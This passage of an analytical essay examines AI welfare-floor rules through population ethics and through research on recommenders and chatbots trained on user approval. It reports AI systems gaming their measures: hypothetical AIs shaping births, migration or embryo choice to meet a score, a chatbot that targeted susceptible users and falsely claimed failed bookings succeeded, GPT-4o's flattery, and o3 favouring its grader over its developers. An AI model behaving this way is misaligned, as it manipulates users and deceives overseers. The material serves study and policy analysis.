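The average score in an empty world is 0/0, so whether it breaks the rule depends on how the software handles that calculation. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0/0 gives a special value meaning "not a number", and the test "is this lower than 7?" returns false, so a program using that test would find no breach. If the rule uses the total instead, an empty world breaks it, but only because life in this society is good on balance and the total therefore falls to zero. If the total had been negative at the reference date, an empty world would count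 as an improvement.

Parfit describes how the case in the last row could happen. In his example, people discover how to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, and everyone chooses to do so. Human history ends when they die, but nobody is worse off. Parfit thought this would be very much worse than a future with people in it, because later generations might have flourished for millions of years. An AI under a person-affecting floor could offer everyone this choice without violating the floor.

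### Five conditions that cannot all hold

All of these measures go wrong somewhere, so it is natural to look for a better one. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy the following five conditions. Informally, and other things being equal, they are:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
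- **General non-extreme priority.** There is some number of people for whom having excellent lives instead of barely good ones matters at least as much as a slight improvement in one other person's life, however bad that life is.
- **Non-elitism.** Suppose one person is at the top and a large enough group is far below. It is at least as good for the same number of people all to be just below the top.
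- **Weak non-sadism.** Some number of bad lives is bad enough that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- **Weak quality addition.** Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius assumes that all five hold and derives a contradiction. The ranking may leave some populations unranked, but it must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

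Each of the measures above violates at least one condition. The total view violates weak quality addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of agony. Averages, critical levels and antifrustrationism violate weak non-sadism; the example of the two miserable lives and the forty good ones shows this for averages. A ranking by the lowest score violates general non-extreme priority, because it favors a slight gain for the worst-off person however much others lose. A strict person-affecting view violates egalitarian dominance when the two populations have no members in common, because it can't rank either above the other.

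Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's suffering. He thinks this would be immoral and that a theory is better for ruling it out, so the theorems don't trouble him. Of the conditions listed above, he would reject general non-extreme priority. A floor without that condition could protect the worst off more firmly, but an empty world easily satisfies a rule that is mainly about suffering.

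Another way to limit the damage is to use the ranking only to identify outcomes that are worse than the starting point, which is all a floor requires. Rival views may agree about many of those. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, they would all support the same policy. In Hong's table, conserving comes out better on the total, the minimum and, if the two future groups are the same size, the average. An AI could therefore be allowed to act only when nothing had got worse on any of several measures. But the 18 newcomers passed every test except the one about harm to particular people, and that test no longer works after a century.

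Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these results to AI and argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Its objectives should be uncertain. It could, for example, leave some outcomes unranked or spread its confidence over several complete rankings. Uncertainty doesn't remove the conflict. If n requirements can't all hold, every ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/n or more. For Arrhenius's five conditions, this means that at least one condition has a 20 per cent or greater chance of being violated, by the AI's own estimate.

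If some outcomes are left unranked, the wording of the floor also matters. A rule that forbids only what is definitely worse would let the AI do anything it can't rank, which could include most large policies, since they change who exists. A rule that allows only what is definitely at least as good might prevent it from building a railway. Asking the public which measure to use might not settle the matter. *Mission Impossible* (2026) shows that when groups hold coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same choice, no policy except a degenerate one can satisfy all of them.

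### Births and borders

An AI could reduce births among people likely to be unhappy without forbidding anyone to have children. It could approve small flats instead of family houses in poor districts, or fund fertility treatment in rich areas and contraception in poor ones. Each policy might be sensible, and couples would regard having fewer children as their own decision. The average would change slowly, because surveys usually interview adults, and a child who isn't born this year wouldn't affect the data for fifteen or eighteen years.

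Migration can raise the average faster. Suppose the 20 people who score 3 move to a neighbouring country where 100 people all score 2. The average at home rises from 7 to 8, and the average next door rises from 2 to 2.17. Both governments can report an improvement, although nobody's score has changed. Bhutan used force to drive out the Lhotshampa, but an AI could get people to leave by letting the schools and hospital in their district close.

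The same floor would obstruct migration that helps people. Suppose ten people who score 3 in their own country would score 6 if they moved to this one. They would gain three points each, and nobody would lose anything. But this country's average would fall from 7 to 6.9 (760 / 110), so the AI could not let them in unless it raised other people's scores.

### Children chosen for contentment

Parents who use IVF can sometimes choose among several embryos, and an AI might offer to predict which one would become the most contented person. How much this could raise the average depends on the quality of the prediction. A rough formula for the gain is

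gain = i × σ × √(r² / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and r² is the share of the variation that the genetic test can predict. The 2 appears because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that among strangers. The factor i measures how far the best of several embryos tends to be above the average, and is about 1.16 for five embryos. If σ is 2 points and the test predicts 1 per cent of the variation, the gain is about 0.16 points. To offset a loss of 0.8 points, the test would have to predict about 24 per cent. For a trait as complicated as temperament, genetic tests have been much closer to 1 per cent.

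A cheerful temperament is an advantage, and many parents would be glad to give their child one. The objection is to an AI using temperament to make up for worse conditions. A rule against harming particular people might forbid an AI from editing an embryo's genes, since that changes what one child will be like, as Ruth's treatment would, but it wouldn't forbid an AI from helping parents choose a different embryo, because then a different child is born, as in Clare's case.

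Selecting people who want little would satisfy every version of the floor. By the earlier formula, score = 5 + c − a, a generation with conditions of 3 and an aspiration level of 1 scores 7. If the generation is as large as the last, its average, total and minimum all meet the floor. Few of its members' wants go unsatisfied, and none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been, because a more demanding generation would have consisted of different people. Selection also gets around two repairs from earlier sections. A cap on how far an AI may shift anyone's aspirations doesn't apply, because the AI has shifted nobody's. A survey that asks people whether life used to be better won't help, because these people have never lived any other way.

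### Minds that are easy to please

An AI that creates digital minds might not have to wait for a new generation to grow up. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses machine minds that could have experiences and desires. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, a designer could give a mind preferences trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. Some theories count a preference only if it is reasonable, if the person endorses having it, or if satisfying it brings joy. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet such requirements too. The minds might want love, knowledge and achievement, as humans do, but live in a virtual world where these were easy to get.

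If the survey counted digital minds, the AI could let the scores of all 100 humans fall to 2 and keep the average at 7 by running 167 digital minds that scored 10, since (200 + 1,670) / 267 = 7.004. Leaving digital minds out of the survey would protect the humans, but the rule would then place no limit on how badly the AI treated those minds. Excluding them would also be hard to justify if they had experiences. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

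They propose a compromise for elections that could also work for surveys. If humans could duplicate themselves, someone who did so might have to share one vote with their copies. Under a similar rule for surveys, 167 copies of one mind would count as one respondent, and the average in the example would be 210 / 101 = 2.08. The AI could respond by making each mind slightly different, and then someone would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately.

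*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One such mind might gain more from resources than any human could, or there might be a great many of them. A survey scale that stops at 10 limits how much a single ecstatic mind can raise the average, but not the effect of adding many such minds.

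### Replacing people with happier beings

The case for replacement starts from what most people judge about Clare. If she ought to have the child who will live to eighty, happier lives seem better even when different people live them. Hong extends this to a case where the resources that support one happy human could support ten AIs, each with a hundred times that person's well-being. Humans are replaced one at a time, each by ten such AIs, until none are left. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the world without humans is the best in the sequence.

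Hong finds that every step is acceptable under the total, average and most critical-level views, and under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the well-being of the worst off. Weak person-affecting views allow other considerations to outweigh harm to particular people, so the steps can be acceptable under them too. They aren't acceptable under a strict person-affecting view, but only because it doesn't rank populations with different members, so it also doesn't imply that replacing humanity would be worse. A welfare floor only permits replacement, whereas a rule to maximise well-being might require it, but the AI would still replace existing beings whenever creating new ones took fewer resources than looking after them.

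Singer argues that people are not replaceable because they see themselves as existing over time and want to go on living. Killing someone thwarts that wish, and he thinks another person's birth can't make up for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a wish to live, newly created ones should be able to as well. Singer developed the debit view in reply, so McMahan's objections to that view also weaken this defence.

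All of this concerns killing, which replacement doesn't require. The present generation could live out their lives while the AI discouraged births and created other beings to succeed them. This would still thwart the wishes of many people who want grandchildren or want humanity to continue, but such wishes offer weaker protection than a right not to be killed.

Hong's own solution is to count the well-being of groups as well as individuals. He imagines a choice between a nature reserve that would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year and a shopping mall that would destroy their habitat but give 1,000 people 1 unit each. The mall would produce 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, yet many people think it would be worse to wipe out the bears. Hong gives priority to groups that are badly off, much as prioritarians do with individuals, and concludes that replacing humanity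 entirely would make the world worse. A floor for each group would also protect the 20 people at 3, if the rule recognised them as a group. But whoever defined the groups could leave them out or merge them with the other 80.

Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise instead. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent, a supporter of the total view would get almost everything they wanted. Humans might still be very well off, because an economy with digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. But the arrangement would be hard to sustain if digital minds vastly outnumbered humans. Designers could create minds that reliably supported it, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent may be objectionable.

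### Holding the population to a forecast

Lawmakers could fix in advance the population used to calculate average well-being, so that the AI would gain nothing by changing who is born. Statisticians would forecast how many people of each kind would be alive in each future year if the AI did nothing (the inaction baseline). They would then calculate the average with those numbers, regardless of who was actually born.

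In the first example, the forecast includes a better-off group of 80 people and a worse-off group of 20. If the 20 are never born, the statisticians enter them at their forecast score of 3. The average after the project is then (576 + 60) / 100 = 6.36, which breaches the rule. The rule ignores anyone beyond the forecast, so the 167 digital minds would not help the AI. The 18 newcomers would not help either, unless they could take the places of the missing 20. To prevent that substitution, the forecast has to track each group's circumstances as well as its size.

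The forecast must be of places in society, not of particular people. Singer describes a "prior existence" view, which counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. He points out that this view gives no reason to reject Business As Usual, because the people who suffer from it would not exist under the other policy. A forecast of places does give a reason, because the rule then applies to whoever fills those places. If the forecast is for 100 people in 2150, the rule covers the well-being of whichever 100 people are alive then.

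The main problem is that nobody can accurately forecast a population a century ahead. If the statisticians expect 25 worse-off people instead of 20, the average drops from 7 to 6.75, an error almost a third as large as the effect of the project. People beyond the forecast number are also unprotected, so the AI could create 50 people who score 1 without affecting the result. Lawmakers could let these extra people count against the AI but never in its favour. This matches the common belief that it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not a duty to have one who will be happy. But the AI would then have a reason to discourage every birth beyond the forecast, since any child might be unhappy.

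People who want little could also fill the forecast places. To prevent this, the statisticians would have to forecast aspirations too, and measure conditions against that forecast. A generation with conditions of 3 and a forecast aspiration level of 5 would score 5 + 3 − 5 = 3, which would reveal the breach. But the rule would then measure later generations' well-being by wants they may not have, as the economists' rule of non-declining welfare does.

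A ban on influencing births or migration to meet the floor would not need a forecast. It could not cover every influence on births, because schools, housing and transport all affect who is born. A ban that wide would also stop the AI from advising Clare to wait two months. If the ban covers only influence meant to protect the score, the AI may advise her for other reasons, but someone must then establish why it did. An AI that runs a country's housing policy will usually have another reason for building small flats. Auditors could avoid judging motive by approving a plan only if it would comply without any change in the population, but checking this would again require the forecast.

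They would also have to decide whether to update the forecast. If they never did, the rule would go on counting children whom couples had freely decided not to have. If they updated the forecast every five years, the AI could keep one of the 20 worse-off places from being filled between updates. No forecast would show more than one person missing, but after a century all 20 would be gone.

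## Feeds and chatbots trained on users' satisfaction

For about a decade, companies have been training recommendation systems, and more recently chatbots, on how satisfied people say they are. No government has put an AI in charge of a society's well-being, so these systems are the closest thing to field evidence on how an AI under a welfare floor might behave. Unlike that AI, they are trained to raise a score, not just to keep it from falling, and the score usually measures satisfaction with a video or an answer rather than with life as a whole. But like the AI in the reservoir example, they can influence the people who do the rating.

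### YouTube's move away from watch time

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed the two best-documented early cases from interviews, company statements and technical papers. One was at YouTube, where engineers in the early 2010s were building a system to suggest the next video. Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer, argued that the system should aim to increase watch time instead of the number of views. He reasoned that viewers are by definition happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, and in 2016 alone its engineers found around 150 small changes that increased watch time.

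Google later acknowledged that people can watch for longer without having a good experience. From about 2015, YouTube asked some users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations and used their answers to adjust the system.

YouTube also stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen further. A rule that watch time must not fall would therefore have been broken at three weeks but not at three months. Goodrow attributes the recovery to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. But they may also have got used to what was on offer. Few people would regret losing "World's Worst Parents", but watch time could also have recovered if YouTube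 had hidden something valuable and viewers had stopped missing it.

### How a survey answer becomes a ranking

A platform can't ask everyone about every video, so it asks a few people and predicts the rest. It shows a short question to a random sample of users. Engineers then train a model to predict the answers from what the platform already knows, such as what each person has watched and what the video is about. The model can estimate the chance that any user would be satisfied with any video, and the ranking formula combines this estimate with predictions of clicks, likes and comments. In simplified form,

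ranking score = P(engages) + w × P(satisfied)

where w is the weight on satisfaction. Suppose a cliffhanger clip has an 80 per cent chance of holding someone's attention and a 30 per cent chance of satisfying them, while a repair tutorial has chances of 50 and 70 per cent. The clip scores 0.8 + 0.3w and the tutorial 0.5 + 0.7w, so the tutorial comes first only if w is above 0.75. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys even if w is too small to change much.

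The formula also responds to the answer a person is likely to give, whatever the reason. If someone's standards drop until the clip satisfies them, P(satisfied) rises and they see more clips.

### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In December 2017 two Facebook researchers wrote that passively scrolling through social media may make people feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with people they care about can help. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Facebook regularly asked a panel of thousands of people what content they had found most meaningful, and it trained a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions. It also changed its video recommendations, and estimated that this reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50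 million hours a day. A rule that time spent must not fall would have forbidden this change, which the company defended as good for users.

Internal documents suggest that the company also had a commercial motive. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN, Metz writes that people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and that Facebook quickly drew up the new metric in response. The metric gave points for each kind of interaction. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an emoji reaction, including the angry face, was worth five times as much as a like. A post with 30 angry faces would therefore outscore one with 100 likes, by 150 points to 100.

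The Wall Street Journal (2021) cited internal memos in which staff warned that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage, which drew comments and reactions and so ranked well. One team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed, and that a ranking change was not their source. One of its engineering executives said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team working to stop them.

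Columbia Journalism Review summarised the Journal's report as saying that the change had done nothing to improve users' well-being. The memos it quotes don't establish that, because they describe what happened to political and news posts, not how users felt. A user who saw more family photographs and more angry politics could have ended up better or worse off. Stray had already noted in 2020 that Facebook had published no evaluation of the change's effect on well-being.

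Facebook's reasoning had several steps, any of which could fail on its own. It assumed that well-being depended on active use, that active use depended on interactions people found meaningful, and that those interactions depended on comments and reactions a model could predict. Publishers could easily generate more comments, though they had no influence over whether active use was good for people. Because outrage earned points, a rule that the points must not fall would not have been broken.

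### Survey-based ranking in 2026

Surveys are now an ordinary part of ranking at Meta, Facebook's parent company. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) confirms that some of Meta's predictions are based on them. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for short videos. Every day the app asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or no and train a small model on the results. When Meta's older rules of thumb identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent.

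In a trial with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Satisfaction and engagement rose together, whereas in 2017 Meta had to give up one for the other. The simplest explanation is that people saw videos they liked better. Over a longer period, though, such ratings could also rise because the feed had narrowed people's interests to what it could easily supply, or because people who gave up on the app had stopped answering its surveys. Meta weights the answers to correct for users who skip the question, but it can't survey those who have left.

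The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared how well three questions predicted whether people came back the next day, using between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. Asking how likely people were to come back to the app for more posts of the same kind predicted this best, better than asking whether a video had been worth their time. Answers to these two questions had a correlation of 0.63, which means they shared about 40 per cent of their variation (0.63² ≈ 0.40). The remaining 60 per cent leaves room for a feed to score higher on one question without scoring higher on the other. Somebody who wishes they could stop using the app might truthfully answer "very likely" to the question about returning and "not at all" to the one about their time.

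### Recommenders that move people's tastes

A platform that changed its users' tastes would be hard to detect from outside, because nobody can see what those tastes would otherwise have been. Researchers can see this in a simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users value a video more the closer it lies to that direction. All the users start with roughly the same taste and drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. In some parts of the circle they choose more predictably, which makes them easier to serve.

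Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to optimise only for the user's next choice, and another to maximise value over a whole series of choices, using reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). They then calculated the videos' value by three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if shown random videos.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random videos |
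|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored best when judged by users' current tastes because it had moved most users' tastes to one part of the circle. Its recommendations were worth nothing when judged by the tastes users started with. Its objective had given it an influence incentive, meaning an incentive to change users' tastes.

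The penalty in the last two rows gives equal weight to value by all three standards. Random videos stand in for the inaction baseline. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender's value measured by current tastes fell 30 per cent, but its value measured by starting tastes rose from about zero to 6.21.

Suppose a regulator had required recommenders to score at least 5.71, which is what the short-sighted recommender scored when judged by people's current tastes. The far-sighted recommender that overwrote people's tastes would have passed with 7.49, while the far-sighted one with the penalty, which mostly left their tastes alone, would have failed with 5.28.

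These results show that the incentive can work as the theory predicts, but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would gain by manipulating people, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like that. Real users also have beliefs, friends and other sources of entertainment. The penalty discourages all changes of taste that random videos would not have caused, including someone's discovery that they love opera. It also depends on estimating tastes that no real platform can observe. When Carroll and colleagues estimated tastes with a model trained only on users' choices, the far-sighted recommender without the penalty appeared to score 1.28 by users' starting tastes, when its true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order, so an auditor using them would have picked the safer system but underestimated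 how bad the other one was.

### A chatbot that singles out the susceptible

Later experiments looked for the same incentive in language models, which talk to people instead of only choosing what to show them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then retrained it on those ratings and repeated the process. In the conversations, the users talked through a personal problem, booked a trip, asked whether to try something risky, or discussed politics.

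Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those simulated users rewarded support. It agreed with political views, however extreme. When the booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, since users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

In the therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues then made most users sensible and a few susceptible, meaning the few would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and to encourage them, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. This is easy to miss in an average. If 980 users out of 1,000 keep giving a 7 and the other 20 go from 7 to 10, the average rises to 7.06. An inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have a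 36 per cent chance of seeing none with the 20 susceptible users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem, because the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original.

Adding ordinary safety training did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather.

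This result is more relevant to welfare floors than the more alarming ones about drugs. The chatbot could not give the user what they wanted, so it tried to change what they wanted. Elster's fox persuades himself that the grapes are sour, whereas here the chatbot did the persuading. A reviewer would also find it hard to object to any single message, because asking about the weather can be good advice.

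The users were all artificial, and Williams and colleagues say that some of them behaved unrealistically. The models were also small and are now old, though the same problems appeared in a model with more than three times as many parameters. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when some raters reward it, but it doesn't establish how many real people would reward manipulation.

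### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Five months later OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

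OpenAI trains its models with rewards for such things as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, the company said that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

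Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong. A rule that approval must not fall would have allowed the release for the same reason.

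OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can rise while advice gets worse, at least by the company's own standards. It doesn't show that users were worse off on average, because OpenAI reported no measurements of that. The episode was short, so people could compare the new version with the one they had used days before. That would have been harder if the flattery had increased a little each month.

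*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both views can be right, because a complaint often points to a particular failure, such as a wrong answer, while praise may only mean that the user enjoyed the reply.

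### Conversations that users rated highly

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined a much larger number of real conversations for three ways in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might weaken people's control over their own lives. It could leave them with false beliefs, replace their values with its own judgments, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell this person that the land is only scrub. It could also get the facts right but gradually press them into thinking that economic needs should come first, which is roughly how an AI would teach people to like plastic trees.

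An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were far more common, with rates between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. These figures measure the potential for distortion rather than actual harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the person did next.

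To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users had usually asked Claude for what it gave them, such as a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or a text to send an ex-partner.

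The ratings were different where there were signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently sent messages that didn't feel like their own, or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, gave below-average ratings. This is partly because the system often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to praise it. But users who had apparently taken on false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief, not regret.

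Users who leave ratings are not typical, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The study also covers only one company's chatbot. But it shows that ratings can be high in the very conversations where someone's judgment is most at risk. A company that trained directly on those ratings would reward such conversations.

Anthropic's training doesn't seem to strongly reward answers that take over a user's judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such a model predicts how people would rate an answer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment. This is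 less worrying than the result of Williams and colleagues, who trained on users' ratings alone, but a reward with so little effect on the problem doesn't reduce it either.

### Asking people later

If immediate approval is misleading, companies could ask people again after they have had time to see the results. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

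*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. This supports asking users about more than enjoyment, since enjoyment alone would have favoured the feed they were less inclined to return to.

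Outside researchers have worked with Meta employees to test slower feedback on Facebook. Their experiment, described in WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, makes volunteers' feeds respond to the volunteers' feedback over several months.

A delayed survey reveals a problem only if the user has come to see it. It would probably pick up someone's regret about sending a message, but not the harm to a user who became convinced of a conspiracy and is still grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. The chatbot would also score better if it kept that user convinced until the survey. Similarly, a feed that had lowered someone's standards would probably get good ratings for as long as those standards stayed low.

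### Training that favours pleasing the grader

The systems above went wrong because they learned to produce whatever answers people rewarded. Researchers have since asked whether models also learn to work out who is grading them and aim for that grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem that this is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

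To separate the effect of the grader's preferences from that of OpenAI's leadership's preferences, researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

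| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The versions came from a single training run for the reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. None of these versions was the model that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preference more on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Explicitly training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

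This study isn't about users' satisfaction, and nobody has repeated it with a welfare statistic in place of the grader. If the tendency carried over, the statistical office that runs the survey would become the grader. An AI trying to protect the flooded families and one trying to satisfy the office would both repair houses as long as repairs were the only way to keep the score up. They would behave differently only once an easier way appeared, which might be years after people had come to trust them.

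The method could also help test such an AI before anyone relied on it. Auditors could lead one copy to believe that the office counts only people's answers about their lives, and another to believe that it also inspects their houses. They could then ask each copy for a plan for the reservoir. If only the second copy planned any repairs, the AI's concern for houses would depend on the inspection.

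### What nobody has yet shown

In simulations, systems trained on approval have changed people's tastes and talked them out of what they wanted. Users' approval of deployed chatbots has risen, or stayed above average, while the advice got worse or people's judgment was at risk. But nobody has shown a deployed system lowering a population's expectations to meet a target.

Researchers could not tell from the usual data whether a feed had lowered its users' standards. When Meta tested a new ranking, it compared people who had the ranking with people who didn't, and asked each group to rate the videos it was shown. If the new ranking had lowered its users' standards, they would have given higher ratings, just as they would if the videos had improved.

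Platforms could find out by keeping some users on the old feed for a year and then swapping the two groups' feeds for a day. In the earlier formula, score = 5 + c − a, c now stands for the quality of the feed. Suppose both groups give their own feed a 7.

| | New feed is as good as the old | New feed is worse, but its users expect less |
|---|---|---|
| Old-feed users rate the old feed | 5 + 7 − 5 = 7 | 5 + 7 − 5 = 7 |
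| New-feed users rate the new feed | 5 + 7 − 5 = 7 | 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 |
| Old-feed users rate the new feed | 5 + 7 − 5 = 7 | 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 |
| New-feed users rate the old feed | 5 + 7 − 5 = 7 | 5 + 7 − 3 = 9 |

The first two rows come from the ordinary survey and are the same in both cases. The last two come from the swap and show lower expectations as a four-point gap. If each group preferred the feed it was used to, the test would show that their tastes had diverged, but not which group was worse off as a result.

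The test needs people who still have their old standards because the system has left them alone. A video app can easily leave out some of its users. An AI that managed a national economy would have to leave out a whole region, and people there would still talk to relatives elsewhere, whose standards may have changed.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union bans some attempts to change people. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age,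 disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The wording covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate people. This deals with one problem that came up in the study by Williams and colleagues, where the model singled out susceptible users although nobody had told it to.

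But the other conditions would exclude much of what that model did. Encouraging a vulnerable person to take drugs could well count as significant harm, but talking someone out of a trip to New York almost certainly would not, even if the chatbot did it to a million people. The clause on vulnerability doesn't list being gullible or depending too much on a chatbot, the traits that marked out the susceptible users. Many of the people in Anthropic's study had asked for a verdict or a script, and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that gives people what they ask for isn't using a manipulative technique.

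It would be even harder to apply the ban to lowered expectations. Suppose the AI in the reservoir example commissioned accurate, clearly labelled programmes about families who live happily in small, damp houses. The programmes would deceive nobody, but the flooded families might come to expect less. They could do so without making any particular decision that a court could examine, and their harm would have come from the flood, not from anything they were persuaded to do.

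## Eight objectives for an AI that can change what people want

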